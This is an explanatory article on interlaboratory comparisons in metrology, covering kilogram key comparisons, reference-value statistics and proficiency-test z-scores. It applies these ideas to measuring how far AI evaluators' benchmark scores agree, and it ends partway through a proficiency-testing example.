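# Interlaboratory comparisons and proficiency testing for AI evaluations

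## What it means for two evaluators to agree

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same sample, or matching samples, and an organizer compares their results. Engineers often call this a round robin, and chemists a ring test. Laboratories that test drinking water or patients' blood do this routinely, because their results tend to differ by more than each laboratory's own error estimate would suggest. AI evaluators are a newer kind of laboratory. They include any organization that runs AI evaluations, whether a government institute, a company or a non-profit. They test a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and report the share it gets right. It is unclear how far apart the scores of two competent evaluators may be when they test the same model on the same benchmark.

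A regulator can look up what it means for two laboratories to agree on the amount of lead in drinking water, but almost nobody can look up the equivalent for AI models. Consistent practices that would make AI evaluations reproducible "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for public comment in early 2026. Metrology, the science of measurement, does have the vocabulary for asking what agreement means, and that vocabulary is easier to learn from the water example.

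### One jug of water, two laboratories

Suppose a town splits a well-mixed jug of tap water between two laboratories and asks each to measure the lead in it five times. Laboratory A gets 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 micrograms per litre. Laboratory B gets 10.8, 10.9, 11.0, 11.1 and 11.2. If the legal limit were 10, A would pass the water and B would fail it, even though each laboratory's own readings match closely.

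The town's request did not specify exactly what to measure. JCGM (2012), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which keeps the field's official vocabulary, defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". In practice that means an exactly specified quantity. Lead is a substance, not a quantity, and the committee calls it an error when chemists use a substance's name for the measurand. The concentration of dissolved lead in the jug is one measurand, and the concentration of all the lead, including particles shed by old pipes, is another. If A filtered its half and B did not, both laboratories could be right even if their results differed.

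If both set out to measure total lead, though, then at least one of them has a bias, a systematic error that stays constant or shifts predictably from one reading to the next. If A calibrated its instrument with a solution slightly stronger than the label states, all its readings would come out low, and repeating the measurement would not reveal the error. *Bias*, a course page from the French life-sciences school AgroParisTech, divides total bias into two parts that add together, one from the method and one from the laboratory. Two laboratories that use the same flawed method share its bias, so their close agreement does not show the town whether the method is right.

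Measurement uncertainty is the stated range in which a laboratory believes the measured quantity lies. If A calculated its range only from the scatter of its five readings, it would report about 9.0 ± 0.14. B would likewise report 11.0 ± 0.14, and the two ranges would not come close to overlapping. JCGM's *2.26 measurement uncertainty* also includes components from systematic effects in its definition, so these ranges are too narrow. A laboratory therefore has to estimate errors it cannot detect on its own, and comparing results with other laboratories is the most direct way to check whether its estimate was large enough.

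Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement within a short time, in the same place and with the same procedure, operators and instruments. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories measure the same thing with their own people and instruments, and possibly their own procedures. JCGM advises anyone who quotes a reproducibility figure to list which conditions changed and which did not, since "different laboratories" doesn't specify them. Intermediate precision falls between the two and is how closely one laboratory's results agree over months, as its staff and calibrations change.

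Statisticians usually write a single reading as a sum of three terms:

reading = true value + the laboratory's own bias + scatter

If the laboratories' biases vary with variance s_L² (the between-laboratory variance) and the scatter has variance s_r² (the repeatability variance), then the reproducibility variance is

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

In the example, s_r² is 0.025, and the gap of 2 between the two averages gives an s_L² of about 2.0. The repeatability standard deviation is about 0.16 micrograms per litre, and the reproducibility standard deviation is about 1.4, roughly nine times as large. (Two laboratories give only a very rough estimate of s_L², so real exercises recruit more.) Averaging n readings divides s_r² by n but does not change s_L², so even after a thousand readings each, A would still pass the water and B would still fail it.

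### Three reasons to compare laboratories

Organizers run interlaboratory comparisons for three purposes, and the design changes with the purpose.

The participants in a key comparison are national measurement institutes, which maintain their countries' standards for units such as the kilogram. They want to establish how closely those standards agree, so that a weight certified in one country is accepted in another. Each institute uses its best method and states the uncertainty of its result.

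Proficiency testing checks working laboratories. At regular intervals, an organizer sends them all the same sample, they measure it as they would a customer's, and the organizer scores each laboratory against a reference value. That value may come from a better method, a certified material or the participants' own results. Chemists have standard formulas for converting a result's distance from the reference value into a score.

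A collaborative study tests a method. Every laboratory follows the same written procedure exactly, and the organizer calculates the method's repeatability and reproducibility from the results. A laboratory that departs from the procedure spoils the study, whereas in proficiency testing the organizer wants to see how each laboratory usually works.

In a comparison of AI evaluators, the comparison sample is the model under test. The organizer must decide whether participants all use the same software and settings or each test the model in their own way. The first design shows how well different evaluators can reproduce the results of one procedure. The second shows how much results depend on the choice of evaluator, which is what a reader of a published score would like to know. A small spread among evaluators who share software does not imply a small spread among evaluators who use their own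 methods.

### From a model to a score

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") are among the evaluators best placed to run such an exercise. The European Union and nine countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia) founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025), when the UK also became its coordinator.

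In July 2026 the members completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which covers evaluations that software grades automatically. Much of it concerns choices that an evaluator has to make and that can move the score. A harness, the software that puts tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them, carries most of these choices out. They enter in roughly this order:

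1. Model version and host. A developer may revise a model without changing its product name. The host is the company whose servers run the model, and it settles matters such as how much text the model accepts at once and how coarsely the servers round the model's internal numbers to save memory. The Network warns that hosts may serve one underlying model "with materially different capabilities".
2. Prompt. This is the text that the harness sends: the task, any instructions or worked examples, and the format in which the model should answer.
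3. Sampling temperature. A model gives a number z to every candidate for the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and software draws one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low T nearly always yields the favourite and a high T yields more variety. Outputs vary somewhat even at temperature zero, for example because hosts process many customers' requests in batches.
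4. Token limit. This caps the length of the model's output. A model that reaches the cap in mid-reasoning gives no answer and usually scores nothing on that task. A related setting, reasoning effort, governs how long the model works before it answers; more effort generally raises scores and costs more.
5. Scaffold. The tools, prompts and control loop that let a model act as an agent, so that it can run a command, read the result and try again. Plain question-and-answer benchmarks need none.
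6. Answer parsing. The rule by which the harness picks the final answer out of the model's text. A rule that searches for "(C)" will miss "the third option".
7. Grading. A program checks the answer against a key or runs tests on submitted code, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) applies a written scoring guide. The Network recommends checking such judges against human graders on a representative sample of answers.

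Evaluators then have to combine repeated attempts into one number, and the rule they choose can affect the score more than all the earlier steps. Suppose a model solves a certain task on 40% of independent attempts and gets five attempts. Its expected score for the task is 0.40 if the evaluator averages over attempts, 0.92 if one success is enough for credit, and 0.32 if a majority of attempts must succeed. An evaluator who reports "accuracy" without naming the rule has not specified the measurand.

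Some of the choices have no single right answer. The Network wants outputs always to be scored uniformly, but it lets the way they are generated depend on the evaluation's purpose. An evaluator who wants to compare prompts or models should hold prompts and settings constant. One who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompts to the model, as part of drawing out its best performance (elicitation). These two evaluators are measuring different quantities, or measurands, even if they use the same benchmark. Metrologists meet the same difficulty when they need the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but can only measure it at 23 °C. They can correct for the difference because they know how much steel expands. Nobody has a comparable coefficient for converting a score at one reasoning effort, or with one prompt, into a score with another.

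Two evaluators can get different scores even when both follow good practice. Evaluators should set aside part of a benchmark for the final run, typically 20 to 30% by the Network's rule of thumb, so that they don't tune their prompts on the tasks they report. If a benchmark comes without such a split, they should make their own. If a model reliably solves 120 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, two evaluators who each draw 50 tasks at random for the final run will get scores whose difference has a standard deviation of about 8.5 percentage points, even though the model behaves identically for both. Using the same split would remove this difference.

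The usual error bar on a benchmark score gives little help in judging whether two evaluators agree, because it treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. For a score of 60% on 200 tasks, one standard error is about 3.5 points. Two evaluators who both run all 200 tasks have the same sample, so this error cancels when a reader subtracts one score from the other. Their results ought to agree more closely than the error bars suggest, and overlapping bars are poor evidence that they agree as well as they should. NIST's report AI 800-3 gives a more refined treatment, using statistical models that split the variation in scores into parts, such as the part due to some tasks being harder than others. It applies them to 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. Estimating a part due to the evaluator would require several evaluators' results on the same AI model.

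The Network's members agree that evaluations should be "in principle, repeatable", and that evaluators should report enough for others to replicate a result, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Reproducibility in the metrologist's sense also requires a measured spread of results, which exists only after several evaluators have done the work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that common guidance should make evaluations more comparable. That seems likely, but one piece of its advice would need care in a comparison. It recommends that evaluators check that their early results broadly match the developer's published scores, and investigate large discrepancies, to catch faults in the way a host serves a model. This is a sensible way to find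 bugs, but it means that evaluators look hardest for mistakes when they disagree with the developer, so their eventual agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Organizers of comparisons in other fields guard against this by collecting every result before any participant sees another's.

### What hangs on the spread

Several developers have published safety frameworks that require measures such as tighter security or a delayed release when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, for instance in hacking or in helping with biological weapons. The developers judge whether a model has reached that level partly from benchmark scores, and each score usually comes from a single organization, often the developer itself.

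How much the missing variance matters depends on its size. Suppose a company treats a score of 50% on a hacking benchmark as its danger line, and one evaluator reports 46%. If evaluators' scores for the same model vary with a standard deviation of one point, a second evaluator would score the model above the line roughly one time in 400. With a standard deviation of five points, that would happen more than one time in four. Both figures assume a bell-shaped spread and ignore the scatter between reruns. The 46% is reassuring in the first case but close to uninformative in the second, and a reader can't tell which case applies from a single evaluator's report.

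Policymakers are putting more weight on independent testing before release, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* noted in July 2026. The new NIST program tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. This works well against memorization of the tasks but helps less with evaluator bias. When one organization tests every model in the same way, its bias affects all their scores roughly equally, so the ranking may be unaffected. But when a score is compared with a fixed danger threshold, the full bias affects the distance between them.

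## National measurement institutes compare their kilograms

Most countries have a national institute that keeps their measurement standards, such as NIST in the United States and PTB in Germany. A chain of calibrations links the scales in a pharmacy or customs office to the national institute, so two countries' measurements agree only as well as their institutes do. By the 1990s many regulators insisted on traceability to their own national institute, which caused problems for exporters who calibrated their instruments elsewhere.

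In 1999, institutes from 38 countries and two international organizations signed an agreement to accept one another's work, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up the agreement, which is called the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement. The BIPM, based near Paris, runs the database that supports it.

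### What the institutes recognize

The signatories want to establish how closely their national standards agree and to let a regulator in one country rely on a calibration certificate from another, according to *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, a summary from Ireland's standards authority, NSAI. Relying on the certificate is justified only if the two countries' standards agree.

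Each institute publishes a list of the calibrations it offers, with the uncertainty it claims for each. Metrologists call these entries calibration and measurement capabilities. For example, an institute might claim that it can calibrate a one-kilogram weight to within 40 micrograms (µg). Its results in comparisons have to support that claim. BIPM's *WG-MRA Guidance Document GD-1*, which concerns comparisons of length, covers the process from planning a comparison to modifying any claims that the results call into question.

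Other institutes review the claims before they appear. Experts in an institute's own regional organization review them first, and then the other regions' organizations do so through a joint committee, as BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2018) describes. For the 2026 review in chemistry and biology, BIPM received 311 new or revised claims, while 27 older ones from Africa and two from the Asia-Pacific region still needed revisions that reviewers had requested.

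BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*, the front page of its database, currently lists 262 participants, 1,292 key comparisons, 786 supplementary comparisons that mostly serve regional needs, and 26,436 published capabilities. At the end of 2025 there were 1,259 key comparisons and 26,157 capabilities. With about twenty capabilities for every key comparison, institutes cannot demonstrate each of their claims directly. Organizers therefore have to state in advance which claims a comparison can support, a question metrologists call "how far the light shines".

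### How a key comparison runs

A committee of specialists in each field decides which comparisons the field needs and names a pilot institute to run each one. The pilot institute registers the comparison in the public database before anyone starts measuring. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) is the official guide to the steps that follow.

The pilot first writes a protocol that describes the comparison sample, how to handle it, what to measure, the main sources of uncertainty that every participant must estimate, and the deadline for results. The pilot also fixes the method for calculating the reference value. Each institute may measure in its own way, because the purpose is "not to require each participant to adopt precisely the same conditions of realization". An organizer of AI comparisons would be making the same choice by letting every evaluator use its own harness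 and settings.

One sample may then go from institute to institute, or each participant may send its own to the pilot, which compares them all. BIPM limits circulation to 18 months except in unusual circumstances. Someone also has to check that the sample has not changed in transit, since a change would look just like a disagreement between institutes.

Each participant sends the pilot its result with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every known source of error and its estimated size. Participants don't see one another's results at this stage. If a result looks wrong, the pilot may ask the institute to check for numerical errors, but it may not reveal the size or direction of the anomaly. These rules guard against a bias that also occurs in AI evaluation, when evaluators look hardest for mistakes in results that disagree with a developer's published score. The protection is imperfect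 because the pilot, which is often a participant too, sees every result. BIPM's *WG-MRA Guidance Document GD-3* even suggests that the pilot enter results in a spreadsheet as they arrive, to catch blunders early.

Once all results are in, the pilot writes Draft A of the report for the participants only. After they agree on it, Draft B goes to the committee for approval. The BIPM then publishes the final report and lists each institute's result and its deviation from the reference value in the database. An institute generally can't withdraw after a bad result, though it may take part in a follow-up comparison if it considers the result unrepresentative.

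The first kilogram comparison took almost exactly a year (Stock, 2021, *First CCM key comparison of kg realizations*). The protocol was ready on 21 October 2019, and the BIPM weighed the samples between November and February. The last institute reported on 29 May 2020, Draft A followed on 20 July, and the final report came out on 16 October.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Maurice Cox, a mathematician at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, published the usual recipe in 2002. Suppose institute i reports a value x_i with standard uncertainty u_i. The reference value is the inverse-variance weighted mean, which gives more say to institutes that claim smaller uncertainties:

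x_ref = Σ(x_i / u_i²) / Σ(1 / u_i²)

u²(x_ref) = 1 / Σ(1 / u_i²)

Next comes a test of whether the results scatter more than their uncertainties allow:

χ² = Σ (x_i − x_ref)² / u_i²

Each term is an institute's distance from the reference value, divided by the institute's uncertainty and then squared. If the N institutes have independent errors and have estimated their uncertainties correctly, the sum should be near N − 1. The results fail the test if a sum that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For four institutes, the limit is 7.8.

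If the test passes, each institute gets a degree of equivalence. This is its deviation from the reference value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that deviation, which is roughly a 95% range:

d_i = x_i − x_ref

U(d_i) = 2 √(u_i² − u²(x_ref))

The minus sign is there because an institute's own result is part of x_ref, so part of its error shifts the reference value in the same direction and cancels when x_ref is subtracted from x_i. For an institute whose result did not enter the mean, the sign is plus. (Proficiency tests of working laboratories usually turn the deviation into a z-score instead.) The degree of equivalence between any two institutes is the difference x_i − x_j, with an expanded uncertainty of 2√(u_i² + u_j²).

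Now suppose four institutes weigh the same one-kilogram weight. They report how far it is above one kilogram:

| Institute | Result (µg) | Standard uncertainty (µg) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 10 |

D claims half the uncertainty of the others, so it counts four times as much as each of them in the weighted mean, which is 36 µg with a standard uncertainty of 7.6 µg. The chi-squared sum is 13.5, well above the limit of 7.8, so the results fail the test. D's deviation is 24 µg, with an expanded uncertainty of 13 µg.

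That expanded uncertainty of 24 µg is too small, because D has pulled the reference value towards its own result. If the mean is recalculated from A, B and C alone, the reference value falls to 4 µg and D's deviation grows to 56 µg, with an expanded uncertainty of 31 µg. The deviation is just as statistically significant as before, since it and its uncertainty grew by the same factor, but the usual formula understates how far D is from its peers.

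The organizer should first ask all four institutes to look for mistakes. If nobody finds one, the organizer can proceed in several ways. For this case, Cox recommended using the median and estimating its uncertainty by simulation. A computer draws a random value for each institute from its stated range, takes the median, and repeats this many thousands of times. He later proposed the largest consistent subset, in which the organizer keeps the biggest group of institutes that passes the chi-squared test and computes the weighted mean from that group.

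The organizer can also keep all the participants and assume that some source of error is missing from every uncertainty budget. Statisticians call what is missing dark uncertainty. The organizer adds the same extra variance to every u_i² until the chi-squared sum falls to N − 1. In this comparison, that requires an extra standard uncertainty of about 25 µg. The extra variance is the part of the between-laboratory variance that the participants' budgets did not cover.

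| Rule | Reference value (µg) | D's distance from it (µg) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean of all four | 36 | 24 |
| Weighted mean with dark uncertainty | 22 | 38 |
| Median | 6 | 54 |
| Largest consistent subset (A, B, C) | 4 | 56 |

D may be right, even though the median and the largest consistent subset make it look like the outlier. Suppose that A, B and C all bought their reference weights from one supplier, whose weights are 56 µg off. They would agree with one another, and both methods would favor them over D, the only correct institute. Three independent results with standard uncertainties of 20 µg would land as close together as 0, 4 and 8 µg only about 4% of the time, which hints that A, B and C either have something in common or have overstated their uncertainties.

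### Seven, nine, then ten kilograms

Until 20 May 2019 the kilogram was the mass of the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder at the BIPM. The definition that took effect that day fixes the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Any institute that can carry out one of two very difficult experiments can now produce a kilogram without reference to the cylinder.

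One is the Kibble balance. The operator first balances a weight against the magnetic force on a coil that carries a current I, then moves the coil through the same magnetic field at speed v and measures the voltage U across it. The field strength and wire length cancel out, so the mass is UI/(gv), where g is the local acceleration of gravity. Quantum electrical standards link U and I to the Planck constant. China's joule balance is a variant. In the other experiment, physicists count the atoms in a sphere of almost pure silicon-28. They calculate the number of atoms from the sphere's volume and the spacing of its atoms, multiply it by the mass of one atom, which follows from the Planck constant, and add the mass of the thin layers on the surface.

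In 2017, before the change, metrologists had eight measurements of the Planck constant, and some differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. So the committee responsible for mass decided to compare the institutes' kilograms regularly. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the third and latest round. To enter, an institute needed a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and a peer-reviewed publication with a detailed uncertainty budget. Ten institutes took part, six with Kibble balances, one with the joule balance and three with silicon spheres.

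Each institute measured one or two of its own weights with its experiment and sent them to the BIPM, which weighed them against one another and against its own standards in March and April 2025. For each weight, the BIPM subtracted its own value from the institute's. The difference doesn't depend on the weight's actual mass, so the BIPM's scale has to stay constant but doesn't have to be correct. The BIPM's weighings added an uncertainty of about 1.5 µg in most cases, compared with 12 to 54 µg for the institutes' experiments. The institutes checked their weights before and after the trip, and 15 of the 18 had changed by no more than 10 µg.

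China's institute, NIM, sent two weights, and its results for them disagreed by 195 µg after the subtraction. NIM rechecked its work and found no error. The organizers could only hypothesize that one of the weights had changed after NIM measured it in the joule balance and before the first stability check. NIM agreed to withdraw that weight and kept the other one in. If NIM had sent only the withdrawn weight, the organizers would have had no second NIM result to compare it with.

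The table gives results, with standard uncertainties, for the six institutes that have taken part in all three rounds. The results are in µg relative to the BIPM's standards, whose values are still based on the old prototype's mass. The last three rows cover each round as a whole. Most of the figures come from *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026).

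| Institute | 2019 round | 2021 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, Canada (Kibble balance) | −3.4 ± 11.8 | +3.8 ± 11.2 | +9.5 ± 11.8 |
| PTB, Germany (silicon sphere) | −39.9 ± 12.8 | −46.3 ± 14.2 | −18.5 ± 13.7 |
| NIST, United States (Kibble balance) | −18.5 ± 27.0 | −15.8 ± 26.6 | −15.0 ± 13.5 |
| NMIJ, Japan (silicon sphere) | −16.6 ± 21.4 | −8.6 ± 23.4 | −21.5 ± 21.0 |
| NIM, China (joule balance) | −30.5 ± 45.6 | +2.0 ± 40.6 | −32.2 ± 29.3 |
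| BIPM (Kibble balance) | +6.4 ± 49.1 | −39.1 ± 41.2 | −17.8 ± 36.1 |
| Participants | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Reference value | −18.8 ± 7.5 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | −10.7 ± 6.4 |
| Chi-squared (limit) | 7.8 (12.6) | 8.9 (15.5) | 5.5 (16.9) |

All three rounds pass the chi-squared test, and in the latest one the scatter is smaller than the stated uncertainties imply. But a chi-squared test over many participants can hide a serious disagreement between the two most precise, as it did in 2021. Canada and Germany claimed the smallest uncertainties in that round, and their results were 50 µg apart, nearly three times the uncertainty of the difference. If they had been the only participants, the chi-squared sum would have been about 7.7 against a limit of 3.8, a clear failure. The seven less precise institutes raised the limit much more than they raised the sum, so the round passed.

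By the 2024 round the gap had shrunk to 28 µg. PTB had meanwhile found a fault in its X-ray analysis of the surface layers on its spheres, which sometimes overestimated the background signal and so underestimated the oxygen. The correction made the layers about 14 µg heavier, and PTB concluded that a similar error had affected its results in the earlier two rounds. That explains roughly half of the 28 µg by which its result rose between 2021 and 2024. The error was about as large as the standard uncertainty PTB had claimed, so its uncertainty budget had allowed for a mistake of that size. The comparison alone could not have located the fault, because it showed only that Canada and Germany disagreed, and either could have been wrong.

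### Why nobody uses their own kilogram yet

If each institute issued weights based on its own experiment, a Canadian and a German weight could differ by 50 µg even though each certificate listed an uncertainty of about 11 to 14 µg. The mass committee has therefore asked all institutes to use one agreed number, the consensus value, until their results agree within their stated uncertainties.

The committee expresses the consensus value as a correction to the old prototype's mass. The first value, in February 2021, was 1 kg − 2 µg, and the next, in March 2023, was 1 kg − 7 µg. Since 1 March 2026 the value has been 1 kg − 12 µg, as BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025) announced. All three have a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, which the committee chose as typical of a mature experiment. This is larger than the uncertainties that Canada, Germany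 and the United States now claim for their own experiments.

The committee bases each value on the plain average of three data sets. For 2026 these were the reference values of the three rounds, which average −14.9 µg. The committee reviews any change of more than 5 µg and can cap it. Because the previous value was −7 µg, it set the new one at −12 µg. Stock and Davidson explain the cap as a way to keep the value stable when experiments improve or the group of participants changes.

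Each new round has come out closer to the old prototype (−18.8 µg, then −15.2 µg, then −10.7 µg), yet the consensus value has moved further from it because of what the early averages included. The committee's plan for the first average, in BIPM's *Meeting of the CCM Task Group on the Phases for the Dissemination* (2019), counted the prototype itself and a 2016 pilot study that had come out about 30 µg higher than the later rounds. Both have now dropped out of the average. If the next round has about the same result as the last, the average of the latest three will be close to −12 µg.

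This caution disadvantages customers who need the most accurate weights. The BIPM reported that the 20 µg was still the largest part of the uncertainty on its own calibrations in 2025. Among other conditions, the committee wants at least five experiments to give consistent results in two consecutive rounds before it ends the arrangement. Stock and colleagues report that each repeat participant's results already agree from round to round within their uncertainties, but institutes still have to use the consensus value. The rounds now take place every three years.

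### Who should set the reference value?

The weighted mean is the best choice if every institute states its uncertainty accurately and the institutes' errors are independent, but neither condition can be safely assumed. An institute that halves its claimed uncertainty quadruples its weight relative to the others, so the method gives overconfident institutes more influence. In 2021, the Canadian and German results disagreed, and together they carried 71% of the weight in the reference value.

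The median ignores claimed uncertainties, so an institute can't gain influence by understating its own. But it also loses information, because a rough result counts as much as a precise one. For the kilogram, the median and the weighted mean were nearly the same in the first two rounds. In the 2024 round, the median of the nine results that entered the reference value was −18.5 µg and the weighted mean was −10.7 µg, a gap larger than the reference value's standard uncertainty. Most of the gap comes from Canada's result, which had 30% of the weight. Without it, the weighted mean would be −19.3 µg.

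Canada's result is not necessarily wrong. The largest consistent subset can mislead because it depends on how many institutes agree, and institutes that share a technique or a supplier don't produce independent results. CMS/ITRI, which took part for Chinese Taipei in 2024, relied on PTB for its sphere's volume, atomic spacing and molar mass. It measured only the surface layers itself, with reference samples that PTB had calibrated, so an error at PTB could carry into its result. (That result did not count towards the reference value, but only because Chinese Taipei is not a full member state.) Japan also took some values for its sphere from an international project, and PTB uses another sphere from the same project.

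Agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence than the number of institutes that agree. In the 2024 round, the seven Kibble and joule balances had a weighted mean of −6.7 µg, and the Japanese and German spheres had one of −19.4 µg. The difference is about 13 µg, with an uncertainty of 14 µg, or somewhat more because the two spheres share some data. The two methods have little in common and agree within this uncertainty, so a fault common to all the balances, or to all the spheres, would have to be small or happen to affect both methods equally.

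Some of the statisticians who advise the institutes think the official rules are too rigid. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, explains the proposals of a task group that he led. Under the 2021 guide, the pilot describes the formula for the reference value in the protocol before the measurements begin, which prevents anybody from picking a formula that favors their own result. The task group argued that a sensible choice depends on the data. As a compromise, it proposed that participants agree beforehand on a procedure for choosing the formula and apply it once the results are in. That works only if the procedure leaves little room for discretion, since a vague one would again let participants favor their own results.

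The task group also wanted committees to exclude a result only for a substantive reason, such as a damaged sample or a faulty instrument, and to investigate further when a statistical test flagged a result. By that standard, the withdrawal of NIM's weight was a borderline case, because the organizers had a plausible explanation and a second weight to check against, but could not prove the explanation.

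In exceptional cases a committee may decline to set a reference value and publish only the differences between pairs of institutes. For Canada and Germany in 2021, the published difference would be 50 µg, with an expanded uncertainty of 36 µg. A buyer could tell from this how far apart the two institutes' kilograms were, without anyone having to decide which was right. Anyone comparing AI evaluators would also have to start without a reference value.

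## Chemical and food laboratories graded against each other

National institutes use their best equipment to compare their kilograms. A commercial laboratory that tests flour for copper applies a routine method to whatever its customers send, and the customers can seldom check the answer. The laboratory validates the method before adopting it, by finding out how accurate it is. It then includes a control material in every run and investigates if the result for that material drifts. Proficiency testing adds an outside check, because both safeguards can miss a bias, for instance if the control is a simple solution and the customers' samples are fatty or gritty.

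FAPAS, a British scheme for food laboratories, wrote a protocol for such tests in 1991, and chemists based the first international protocol on it. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006) revised the international protocol for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) as *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*. The International Association of Geoanalysts (2020) has compatible rules for its GeoPT scheme, which began in 1996 and tests laboratories that analyze rocks. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 covers the competence of organizations that run schemes, and a second standard, ISO 13528, which ISO (2022) last revised, covers the statistics.

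### How a round works

The organizer prepares a batch of material similar to what the laboratories handle every day, tests it, and sends each laboratory a container, usually two to ten times a year. Each laboratory treats its sample as it would a customer's, so it should average several readings only if it does so in routine work. Nobody outside the organizer's office learns the reference value before the deadline, and often it isn't set until the laboratories have submitted their results.

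A laboratory can't correct or withdraw a result after submitting it, even if the error is a misplaced decimal point. In a key comparison, the pilot may ask an institute to check for numerical errors. The stricter rule makes sense for working laboratories because a customer would have received the same error. The organizer's report identifies laboratories only by code, preferably a new random one each round. To discourage participants from comparing results, the organizer may announce that some rounds will contain more than one material.

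The laboratories usually know which sample is the test. Customers and accreditation assessors look at the scores, so analysts are tempted to take special care with it. Thompson and colleagues think organizers can rarely detect this. The temptation is presumably stronger for American clinical laboratories, which face legal penalties for failing. Occasionally an organizer avoids the problem by having an ordinary customer submit the sample.

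### Checking the sample first

Every container has to hold nearly the same material, or the scores will partly reflect differences between containers. The organizer picks at least ten containers at random and remixes the contents of each. A laboratory then analyzes two portions from each container, in random order and in a single run. Differences between two portions from the same container show the laboratory's measurement scatter. If the containers differ by more than that scatter can explain, the batch is uneven.

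In an example from the protocol, a laboratory measured copper in twelve containers of soya flour. The results averaged about 10 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg). Measurement scatter had a variance of 0.061, and differences between containers had a variance of 0.085, which is a standard deviation of about 0.29 mg/kg. Thompson and colleagues allow the containers to differ by 0.3 times the target standard deviation, which the organizer later uses to scale the scores. The target was 1.14 mg/kg, so the allowance was 0.34 mg/kg. At that limit, uneven containers would widen the spread of scores by only about 4%, since √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04.

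The formal test is more lenient than the allowance, which corresponds to a variance between containers of 0.116. The test would have rejected this batch only if the estimated variance had exceeded 0.26. A dozen containers give a rough estimate, and organizers usually mix their batches well, so a strict test would often reject good material. However, the lenient test sometimes passes an uneven batch.

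The organizer also checks that the material survives storage and transport. In another of the protocol's examples, a laboratory kept five samples under stable conditions, exposed five to conditions likely to degrade them, and measured all ten together. If it had measured one group at the start and the other at the end, a shift in the instrument could have been mistaken for decay. The exposed samples averaged 11.70 parts per million and the protected ones 12.66. The protocol allows a change of up to a tenth of the target standard deviation, or 0.12 parts per million here, so the material was unusable.

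### The z-score

Once the results are in, the organizer converts each into a z-score:

z = (x − x_ref) / σ_p

x is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the reference value and σ_p is the target standard deviation, which expresses how much error the users of such results can tolerate. If a laboratory has no bias and its results scatter with a standard deviation of exactly σ_p, about one z-score in 20 will fall outside ±2 and about three in 1,000 outside ±3. By convention, a score within ±2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is questionable, and one beyond 3 calls for action. A laboratory with the same scatter and a constant bias of one σ_p would land beyond 3 about eight times as often.

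The cut-offs are arbitrary, and a score of 2.9 should worry a laboratory almost as much as one of 3.1. Thompson and colleagues also advise against ranking laboratories, because a competent one might score 0.3 in one round and 1.7 in the next by chance. A run of scores is more informative than a single score. A laboratory that scores 1.5 four times in a row never crosses a cut-off, but the sum of its scores divided by the square root of their number is 3.0, which points to a persistent bias. Averaging scores for different substances is riskier, since good results for nine metals can hide a recurring fault in the tenth.

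Suppose the organizer sends the soya flour to ten laboratories, with the target still at 1.14 mg/kg, and gets the invented results below. The third column uses a robust mean as the reference value. The fourth uses the participants' plain average as the reference value and their standard deviation as the target.

| Laboratory | Copper (mg/kg) | z, robust mean and fixed target | z, plain average and spread |
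|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| C | 9.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| D | 9.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| E | 9.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| F | 10.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| G | 10.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| H | 10.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| I | 11.0 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| J | 14.5 | +3.9 | +2.4 |

A robust mean limits the influence of outliers without discarding them. The usual method, which ISO (2015) includes as Algorithm A, starts from the median, which is 10.0 here. The organizer multiplies the median distance from that value, 0.6, by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 0.89. Any result more than 1.5 times this spread from the center is then moved to that limit, so A's 7.4 becomes 8.7 and J's 14.5 becomes 11.3. The organizer recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the adjusted results, multiplies the standard deviation by 1.134 to compensate for moving the outliers,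 and repeats the procedure with the new center and spread until they barely change. In this round, the final mean is 10.01 and the final standard deviation is 1.05, so J's result counts as 11.6.

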